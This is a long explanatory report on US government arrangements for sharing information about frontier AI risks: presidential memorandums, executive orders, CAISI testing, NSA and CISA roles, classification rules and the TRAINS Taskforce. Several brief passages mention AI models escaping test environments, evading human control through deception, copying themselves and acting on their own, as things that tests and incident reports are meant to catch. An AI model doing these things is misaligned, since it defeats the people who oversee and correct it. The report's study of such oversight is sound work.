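# How US national security agencies share information about risks from advanced AI, and the memorandums that govern it

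## Who holds the information, and what rules keep it apart

In the United States, several organizations each hold part of what is known about advanced AI and national security. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) test them first and know them best. A small center in the Commerce Department tests some of these models by agreement with the companies. Intelligence agencies follow foreign AI programs and attempts at theft, and the military learns from its own use of the technology. Two presidents have tried to bring this knowledge together, chiefly through national security memorandums, which are presidential directives to defense and intelligence agencies. President Joe Biden signed one on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024. President Donald Trump replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

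How much such a directive can change depends on older secrecy rules, most of which officials wrote with spies, weapons and terrorists in mind. A hypothetical case helps show how those rules work.

### One finding and the people who might learn of it

If a company testing a model before release finds that the model can guide a hacker of ordinary skill through most of an attack on a regional power grid, only the company knows at first, and it is largely free to decide whether to tell federal testers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026) lets developers offer officials early access to their strongest models, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing.

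If the company does pick up the phone, the likeliest first call is to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it industry's main point of contact for tests of commercial AI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the standards institute that houses the center, gives a count of more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. That matters in the power grid case, because a model that politely declines to help a hacker tells the tester little about what it could do once someone got around the refusal. (The center has since taken a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in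 *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

CAISI can't fully assess the finding by itself. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI needs other agencies to help judge how badly the attack would hurt a real grid, because that depends partly on secret information about the grid's weak points and what foreign hackers already have. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency testing group that CAISI chairs.

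The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, holds many of those secrets. It gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the government computers that handle classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Its AI Security Center works with companies on protecting AI. Executive Order 14409 also gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to every model and did not say which companies were taking part.

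A different agency would have to warn the power companies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. The Energy Department also has reason to see the finding, because its Idaho laboratory showed in 2007 that a cyberattack could physically wreck a generator, and its weapons laboratories hold the country's nuclear design knowledge. The White House can order any of these agencies to act, but its staff rely on others to tell them about the finding.

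A 2026 case shows how unevenly such news can spread. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios's *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the company had briefed both CISA and the Commerce Department on what Mythos could do. The NSA was already using the model, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. CISA, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access. It got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House cyber office had not yet set clear terms for using the model. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported that CISA was running Mythos on government code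 by July. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. If it is right, CISA knew about the danger roughly two months before it could use the model to look for the flaws itself.

News of a later development seems to have reached even fewer people. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The news stayed secret for months, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei's account of those conversations does not mention CISA. Two days later, DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA had not said whether it made such a request.

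### Four kinds of information

The power grid finding is a test result, a measurement of what a model can do under stated conditions. Test results usually go from the company to the government. Sharing in the other direction is less certain, because under Executive Order 14409 officials share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company could therefore hand over a model and not be told the details of something alarming the government learned about it.

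Intelligence on foreign AI and on theft starts inside the government, but the people who most need it are often outside. NSPM-11 directs the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. It also orders several agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology, including from distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model at scale, without permission, to train a copy of its abilities. Those partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, so agencies are allowed to share it but not required to. Officials may want that latitude because telling a company that a foreign service has copied its model could eventually reveal to that service how the NSA found out.

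An incident report describes something that has already happened, such as a break-in at a laboratory, a criminal's use of a model, or a model's escape from its test environment. The organization that knows most about an incident usually has the most to lose from reporting it. In 2022, Congress addressed part of this problem by telling CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Those rules concern attacks on computer systems, so they would not clearly apply to a model that behaved dangerously in a test. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover both malfunctions and attacks, but its public text does not use the phrase again. NIST lists a CAISI document on key practices for incident readiness and response during training and evaluation.

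Of the four kinds of information, details of software flaws found by AI go out of date fastest. A flaw is dangerous until the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair, and each person who learns of it before then could leak it. Executive Order 14409 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate this work with industry. The government also has a conflict of interest, since the NSA can use an unrepaired flaw to spy on foreign targets. In an interagency review that long predates the current models, officials weigh whether to disclose each flaw the government finds or keep it secret. Defense One pointed out that models like Mythos can speed up both the repairs and the hacking.

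### What officials may classify, and who may see it

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the general rules for classified information. An authorized official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

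The company's finding about the power grid would probably pass that test but fail another. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls, and a private company's evaluation of its own model is normally none of these. That changes if the company does the work under a government contract, or if NSA staff repeat the evaluation and write up what they saw. The NSA's report could then be Secret while the company's account of the same ability remains unclassified on an ordinary server. An NSA official who had read both could confirm to the company that they agreed only if someone there held a clearance and met the other conditions for access.

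Pooling information from different agencies can make it classified. Under section 1.7(e) of the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. For example, test results from ten companies might be harmless individually but together show which parts of the grid nobody can currently defend. Although AI models are out of date within months, an official who cannot settle on an earlier declassification date must normally mark information for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough.

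Nuclear weapons information is subject to stricter rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on weapons design is "Restricted Data", and the government holds that such data is secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it. Obama's order does not change these rules. If the company had been testing its model on nuclear bomb design instead of power grids, its own notes might have been secret before the government saw them. The rules therefore give the Energy Department's laboratories a role in testing AI models for nuclear risks that CAISI could not easily take over.

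Section 4.1(a) of the order requires anyone who reads classified information to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has decided the person requires specific information for lawful government work. The rule limits the harm that any one careless or disloyal person can do, but it also means that someone has to guess in advance who will find a fact useful. For example, a CISA engineer could use the NSA's grid result to explain odd traffic at a utility, but cannot ask for the result without knowing that it exists.

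Since 2010, the default has been that an agency may forward another agency's classified information to a third agency without asking, provided the recipient meets the tests for access. It may also forward the information to certain outsiders, including private operators of critical infrastructure, a category that plainly covers power companies and might cover AI developers, depending on how one reads "critical infrastructure". The exception is originator control, under which the originating agency marks information as needing its consent. This marking is well suited to material that could expose a source. For these purposes the whole Pentagon generally counts as one agency, so a secret from the NSA can reach a military command more easily than it can reach CISA. In an emergency, with an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland, an agency head may disclose even marked information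 to people with no clearance, and must then promptly tell the originator.

Separate computer networks also enforce these divisions. The Pentagon keeps its main Secret network, SIPRNet, apart from the internet, and Top Secret intelligence travels on a different network from either. Copying a file from an unclassified machine to a classified one is fairly routine, but before a file can move the other way, someone with the right authority has to check it for secrets, which takes time. To address this problem, Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 orders "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" (an enclave is a walled-off part of a network).

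Commercial secrecy can prevent agencies from sharing even unclassified findings. A company's unreleased models and test methods are very valuable to its competitors. Officials may not classify information merely to restrain competition, but federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's early access to models is also subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure terms. Depending on how a company and an agency write those terms, CAISI could find the same weakness in two rival models and be unable to tell either company that the other's model shares it. Outsiders cannot easily check how the arrangement works. The White House cyber office declined to produce key documents on it even after settling a public records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses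 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What a memorandum can change

A president can rewrite most of these rules because presidents wrote them. Nuclear Restricted Data and trade secrets are exceptions because Congress protected them by statute.

An executive order and a national security memorandum have the same legal force. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) reached that conclusion on the ground that legal effect depends on the substance of a president's decision, not the form of the document. Unless the text provides otherwise, both kinds of directive stay in force under later presidents until one of them acts to change it. NSM-25 therefore remained in force for more than 16 months after Biden left office, until section 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinded it. A statute is harder to undo because only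 Congress can repeal it.

No statute gives the president a general power to issue such directives, and the Constitution does not mention executive orders (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Their legal effect depends on the authority behind each one. A president can use a memorandum to direct the NSA to share its findings with CISA, but not to override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. Section 7 of NSPM-11 states that the memorandum gives no one a right to sue if an agency ignores it. A memorandum alone also cannot compel a private company to report anything. For that, a president needs authority from a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply that Biden used in 2023. The government can also use its spending to influence companies. Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies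 that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

In practice, executive orders and national security memorandums differ mostly in how public they are. The government normally prints executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, while a president may keep all or part of a national security memorandum secret. The secret part is often a classified annex, a separate attachment that can carry the same authority as the main text but that only cleared people with a need to know may read. Obama's classification order favors using an annex when only a small share of a document is secret, so that everyone else can read the rest. Section 3(d) of NSPM-11 requires an annex within 90 days, "to address sensitive national security issues", but this is not evidence that anyone met the deadline. Such an annex could require agencies to share test results, or ban them from doing so,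 without the public knowing.

### The lessons of 2001, 2010 and 2023

Today's balance between sharing and secrecy owes much to past failures, including the failure to share information before the attacks of September 11, 2001. By March 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency had information that one suspected al-Qaeda member, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles and that another, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held an American visa. It did not get them onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The national commission on the attacks found that agencies had guarded their information too closely and that the system punished people for sharing too much but hardly ever for sharing too little.

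Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law created the position of director of national intelligence, partly to widen access to intelligence across the agencies, and section 1016 required the president to build an "information sharing environment" linking federal, state, local and private bodies. The environment originally covered terrorism information, and Congress later added information on weapons of mass destruction. A company's discovery that its model can attack a power grid would be covered only if someone could tie it to terrorists. No comparable statute backs the AI memorandums.

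Wider access then led to a major leak. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied a large number of files from SIPRNet, which by then also carried diplomatic cables that a junior analyst there had little reason to read. WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Pentagon documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet. Obama ordered agencies that use classified networks to appoint a senior official to oversee how classified information is shared and protected, and to set up programs to detect insider threats, Defense Daily reported.

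Those measures did not stop Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, from posting classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group, where reporters and officials noticed them in 2023. Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance because he helped keep the network running, but his job did not require him to read the intelligence on it. The Pentagon responded by tightening its accounting for Top Secret material and its control of the rooms where people read it. The cross-network exchanges that NSPM-11 calls for face the same weakness because they also need technicians to run them, and the exchanges may hold the AI models themselves.

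## The first reporting duties, 2018 to October 2024

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. It published its final report in March 2021 and disbanded that October, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its members worried mainly that the government would adopt AI too slowly and that other countries would use it against Americans, not that a company might find something alarming in an unreleased model. Even so, they noticed several of the gaps between agencies that later directives tried to close.

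### What the commission proposed

According to NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the problem began in the White House, where separate councils for security, science and economics each ran their own process and nobody below the vice president could reconcile the results. The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to reconcile them.

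The commission drafted the executive order, which appears in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021). Under the draft, agency heads would give the council whatever information its chair requested, "as appropriate and to the extent permitted by law". This duty is fairly weak, because the chair would have to know what to ask for, and an agency that wanted to withhold a finding could argue that sharing it was not appropriate. The draft, which Biden never signed, also left existing lines of authority unchanged.

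A second body was meant to align the Pentagon with the intelligence agencies. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* called it a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology. The idea came from experience: Work, Winnefeld and O'Sullivan (2021), in *Steering in the Right Direction in the Military-Technical Revolution*, recalled that as senior defense and intelligence officials in 2014 they had "almost no way to effectively coordinate" plans and spending across the two communities. They set up a joint panel, which they credit with helping to start Project Maven, an early use of machine learning on intelligence imagery. The panel did not outlast the officials who ran it. (Robert Work was also the commission's vice chair, so this is an advocate's account.)

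Congress allowed but did not require the Pentagon to form such a committee. According to *Steering committee on emerging technology*, a summary of the provision, the committee was to end on October 1, 2024, about three weeks before Biden signed NSM-25.

Other proposals came closer to sharing information about AI risks. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* called for a joint cyber center, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, where agencies would pool intelligence on attacks and coordinate their responses. It also suggested that the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence consider government-wide communities of red teams, testers who try to break a system or make it misbehave. The commissioners thought too few people had the skills for every agency to build its own team.

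NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* found that agencies had no common metrics for judging whether an AI system would work as intended. It recommended that NIST, the standards institute, provide such metrics and update them regularly. It also recommended that each national security agency have a full-time official to coordinate with the others on responsible use. At the time, only the Pentagon had one.

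These proposals dealt with the government's own systems and foreign threats, and none would have required a company to tell the federal government what its next model could do.

### What developers had to report

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks with governments and one another. On October 30, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) made reporting a legal duty for developers of the largest models.

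Section 4.2(a) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The order justified this use of the Act as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. The Act lets the government demand information from industry, and Commerce was already using it to survey defense suppliers. Critics, many of them Republicans, still objected that Congress had written the law to secure supplies, not to supervise software research.

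The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals a model can try to remove them.

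A report had to cover three subjects:

- **Training.** The company had to describe current and planned work on such models, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights.** These are the trained parameters, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The company had to report who owned and held them and what physical and cyber protections it used.
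- **Red-team results.** The company had to report how its models performed in tests based on NIST guidance, and what it had done to reduce the risks.

NIST had 270 days to produce that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The interim rule did not require companies to run such tests, so those that tested carefully would have more bad results to report than those that did not. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a pathogen, for example, had no result to send.

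### Where the order drew the line

The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger until Commerce could define something better. Before a model is trained, its developer has a good idea of how much computing power it will use, but nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA.

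The usual estimate of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of roughly 6.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is just below the reporting threshold of 10^26. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, so the company has to report. The model reaches the threshold at a little under 17 trillion tokens. The two versions would probably have similar abilities, which is a weakness of any such threshold. A developer who found a more efficient training method could also build a more dangerous model and stay under the threshold.

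Meta reported a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024. That was less than two-fifths of the threshold, so the order was aimed mostly at the next generation of models. Companies could have to report before those models existed, though, because the order also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. A model with 20 billion parameters, one-fiftieth the size of the model in the first example, would cross it if trained on one trillion tokens of genetic data, which would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Biological models tend to be much smaller than general ones, and nearly all of them would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26.

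Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs operate well below the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. Reports on clusters could therefore show officials where someone was able to train a reportable model, even if nobody had announced one.

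A separate provision, based on emergency economic powers, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreigner rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Those reports would include the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, but not necessarily anything about what the trained model could do.

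### Who received the reports

The order put Commerce in charge, and the department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. In January 2024, around the 90-day deadline, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report to Commerce, which is evidence that Commerce made the demand. The White House did not say in the announcement how many companies had answered or what they sent.

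In September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would report every quarter on work above the 10^26 threshold, including plans for the next six months, and the bureau would send follow-up questions. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also describes a duty to answer those questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect only a few wealthy technology companies, but Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* warned that they could face civil and criminal penalties for ignoring it.

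The Bureau of Industry and Security took public comments until October 11, 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Neither the NSA nor any other intelligence agency had a stated right to see the reports. Section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence about which models and clusters should trigger a report, but it had no clause on giving them the reports. Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials also may not publish or disclose its information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense.

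This would have helped Commerce in the case of the model that can guide an attack on a power grid, because a developer above the threshold that had tested for such abilities would have had to report the result. But CISA could have warned the power companies only if someone at Commerce had recognized the finding's importance, decided that the law allowed them to share it, and known whom to call.

Other parts of the order required agencies to send information to the White House or to a single department. The Pentagon had to try out AI tools for finding flaws in national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security had to do the same for other government software. Each then had to tell the national security adviser which flaws it had found and fixed. Homeland Security also had to consult the Energy Department and AI companies, assess whether AI could help people make weapons of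 mass destruction, and report to the president. It announced in April 2024 that it had done so. The Energy Department had to build its own tools for testing models on nuclear, biological and other threats.

The order did create a White House AI Council, whose members included the heads of all these departments and the director of national intelligence. An official could have raised an alarming report there. But the council's job was to coordinate policy, and the section creating it gave members no right to see what developers had reported to Commerce.

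### The AI Safety Institute and the August 2024 agreements

Officials learn from company reports only what the company looked for and chose to write down, so Commerce set out to test models itself. Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the creation of the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce placed inside NIST. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI. No statute established the institute, and it could not require anyone to hand over a model.

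The institute therefore needed the companies' consent. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

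Testing gave the institute much better access than a written report could, since its staff could try their own questions on a model instead of relying on the developer's. This access was also easier to lose, because only two companies had signed and either could presumably stop cooperating without breaking any law. Even within Commerce, developers' reports went to the export control bureau, while access for testing went to the institute.

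The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023, a month before Biden's order, within an existing center that worked with companies on cybersecurity. According to OODA Loop's *NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center and Global IC Partners*, the new center was to work with companies, national laboratories and selected foreign partners. A company might therefore talk to the NSA about protecting its model and to the institute about what the model could do.

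Axios reported in November 2024 that nuclear weapons experts at the Energy Department had been testing one of Anthropic's models in a top secret environment since April, to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. This arrangement was between one company and one agency. The agreements announced in August did not set up a place where the institute's testers could work with nuclear, cyber and intelligence specialists on the same model, with access to the secrets needed to judge its answers.

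There was also no general rule for sharing results between agencies. If the Energy Department found that a model could reveal too much about bomb design, no public directive required it to tell the institute, even in unclassified form. The institute also had no duty to send worrying cyber results to the NSA or CISA. Officials could share such results informally, and some probably did.

Section 4.8 of Biden's order left national security matters to a separate memorandum, with a draft due to the president within 270 days. The memorandum had to cover how defense and intelligence agencies should use AI and how they should respond to its use by adversaries. Sharing test results was not among the required subjects, although the stated aim was "a coordinated executive branch approach to managing AI's security risks". Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024.

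## The October 2024 memorandum and the joint testing task force

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, is mostly public. It covers many subjects, including visas for foreign scientists, power for data centers and faster military purchasing. Section 3.3 assigns responsibility for testing frontier models and specifies who should receive the results.

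### The AI Safety Institute as a hub

Section 3.3(c) made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers willing to let officials test their models, before or after release. This mattered because no statute had created the institute. In *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, a senior official calls the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute.

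The institute's job was to lead unclassified testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Within 180 days it had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models with the same abilities. The institute then had to give feedback to the developer and the national security adviser, and to other agencies "as appropriate".

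Section 3.3(f)(i) also required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems to send the institute the results within 30 days of finishing, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, section 3.3(e)(iv) made the institute the main channel for telling the developer. A company would then not have to work out whether warnings from several agencies described the same problem.

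The scope of the 30-day duty is unclear. Section 3.3(d) left agencies free to run their own tests when deciding whether to buy a model, and it kept the institute out of judgments about the government's own national security uses. If a Pentagon office happened to find a dangerous ability while trying out a product, whether it had to share the result with the institute would depend on whether its lawyers read the clause as treating the trial as a safety test.

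### Who would run the classified tests

The NSA, acting through its AI Security Center and in coordination with the institute, had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' ability to detect, create or worsen cyber threats. The tests had to measure how much a misused model could speed up an attack.

The Energy Department's orders were more detailed, perhaps because its staff had already begun such work. The department had to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It was to develop facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including some that used Restricted Data. It also had to write automated tests, give human experts a way to question models directly, and make the legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model quickly into a secure facility. A company would want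 firm legal terms before it put a copy of its most valuable property on a government machine.

Energy had to finish its initial evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it at the right classification level. Where appropriate, testers also had to try versions with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) or other changes that might make the model more capable. Energy then had another 30 days to share its results, so the institute might not learn them until 60 days after the model arrived, and a company could easily release a model in that time.

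Several agencies shared responsibility for classified tests for chemical and biological risks. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to produce a roadmap for the tests, in consultation with the Pentagon and others. Homeland Security had to supply threat information and help interpret results, and Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after Biden signed the memorandum, describes a somewhat larger role for the department in coordinating assessments of these threats across the government.

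The memorandum required the roadmap to address safeguards that would keep anyone from misreading the evaluations as "offensive capability development". If a government laboratory checks whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, a foreign government could mistake the test for weapons research, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids.

The memorandum required CISA to continue applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure and, where appropriate, to join the Pentagon, the FBI and the NSA in publishing unclassified advice on known weaknesses in AI systems. It did not assign CISA any testing of its own.

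### Reports to the president and warnings to companies

Within 270 days, and every year after that, the institute had to send the president a report through the national security adviser. The report had to summarize the assessments of frontier models that the institute had run or received. It also had to state whether any problems they found needed fixing, whether the fixes had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. The institute was to share the report with other agencies "as appropriate".

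The Department of Energy had to submit its own annual assessment, with a summary of each nuclear and radiological evaluation and a recommendation on whether action was needed, which could include steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. This covered the possibility that a company's model might contain nuclear secrets that the company had no legal right to hold or pass on.

The memorandum also required several departments to report each year, for at least five years, on what they had done to carry out their orders. These included the Pentagon, Commerce, Energy and the director of national intelligence, but not Homeland Security, despite its part in the chemical and biological work. The NSA's report had to appear in full as an appendix to both the Pentagon's report and the intelligence director's, so neither could merely summarize it. The memorandum did not require a public version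 of any of these reports.

Section 3.2 dealt with foreign spying on the AI industry. It gave National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify threats to American AI companies and their suppliers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also had to find the weak points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign power could disrupt them.

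The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet issued the same day, describes foreign operations against the AI sector as "a top-tier intelligence priority" and refers to an order to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. Section 3.2 of the memorandum contains no such order, only a general policy of helping private organizations "as necessary". The order may be in the classified annex, or the fact sheet may have overstated what Biden signed. Either way, a company could not tell from the public text which agency, if any, had to warn it.

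### The coordination group

Section 6 created a separate body for the government's own use of AI, the AI National Security Coordination Group. Its members were the chief AI officers, with technical staff, of these organizations:

- the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security
- the White House budget office
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

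The officers from the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office would co-chair it. Commerce was not on the list, but the chief AI officer of any agency on the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, could join.

The group had 45 days to form. It then had to consider how to harmonize the agencies' policies on developing, buying, approving, using and evaluating AI for national security systems. This could include agreements on sharing data. The group also had to send the national security adviser a joint report each year. Because it dealt with the government's own AI, it was not an obvious place to report an alarming result about a commercial model that no agency was using.

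Section 4.1(k) of the memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence director to develop policies for sharing information about safety or security risks in contractors' AI systems that agencies used. If an Army unit found that a contractor's model leaked sensitive data, for example, an intelligence agency using the same model could learn of it. The clause applied to sharing across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the public text did not extend it to civilian departments that might have bought the same product.

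### What the framework and the annex added

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied the memorandum and set rules for agencies' own use of AI in national security systems. It banned some uses, such as removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Before using AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions.

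The framework also required or encouraged several kinds of reporting, nearly all of it to more senior officials. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Agencies had to send the adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses. The framework asked agencies only to consider having oversight officials report misuse to their own leaders and, as applicable, to the defense secretary and the intelligence director. The public would get an annual count of waivers. If waiving a safeguard on a model led to problems, the White House might hear quickly, but the framework did not require anyone to tell another agency using the same model.

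According to CSIS, one reason for having two documents was to make the framework easier to amend. A committee of deputy department heads could approve changes without a new presidential memorandum.

Little is public about the classified annex. Section 1(a) of the memorandum describes it as covering additional sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI". Agencies had to include their tasks under the annex in their annual reports, so it evidently contained orders as well as background. Some of those orders may have filled gaps in the public text, such as the lack of a duty to warn companies.

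### The TRAINS Taskforce

None of the clauses above required the institute, the NSA and the Energy Department to test the same model together. On November 20, 2024, less than a month after the memorandum was signed, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which could conduct such joint tests. NSM-25 does not call for the task force by name, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way of carrying out the memorandum.

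The institute chaired the task force. The founding members from outside the Commerce Department were the Pentagon, including its chief AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA was the only member of the intelligence community that the announcement named. Including CISA was an improvement on the memorandum, which had not guaranteed it access to test results.

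Members agreed to develop new tests and benchmarks and to work together on national security risk assessments and red-teaming. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members would also lend one another experts and technical facilities. This was useful because few people understand both language models and specialized subjects such as nerve agents.

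Pacific Northwest, one of the laboratories, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the head of its generative AI work, to the task force. Baweja described it as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment, according to PNNL (2024). That was an expectation at the outset, and the laboratory reported no completed tests.

The task force continued after the change of president and the institute's conversion into CAISI. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update that NIST added to the original announcement. The update does not name the new members. The group's growth is also hard to measure because it depends on whether the NSA is counted separately from the Pentagon. NIST's announcement describes joint work but gives no rule on which members may see a result, or how soon.

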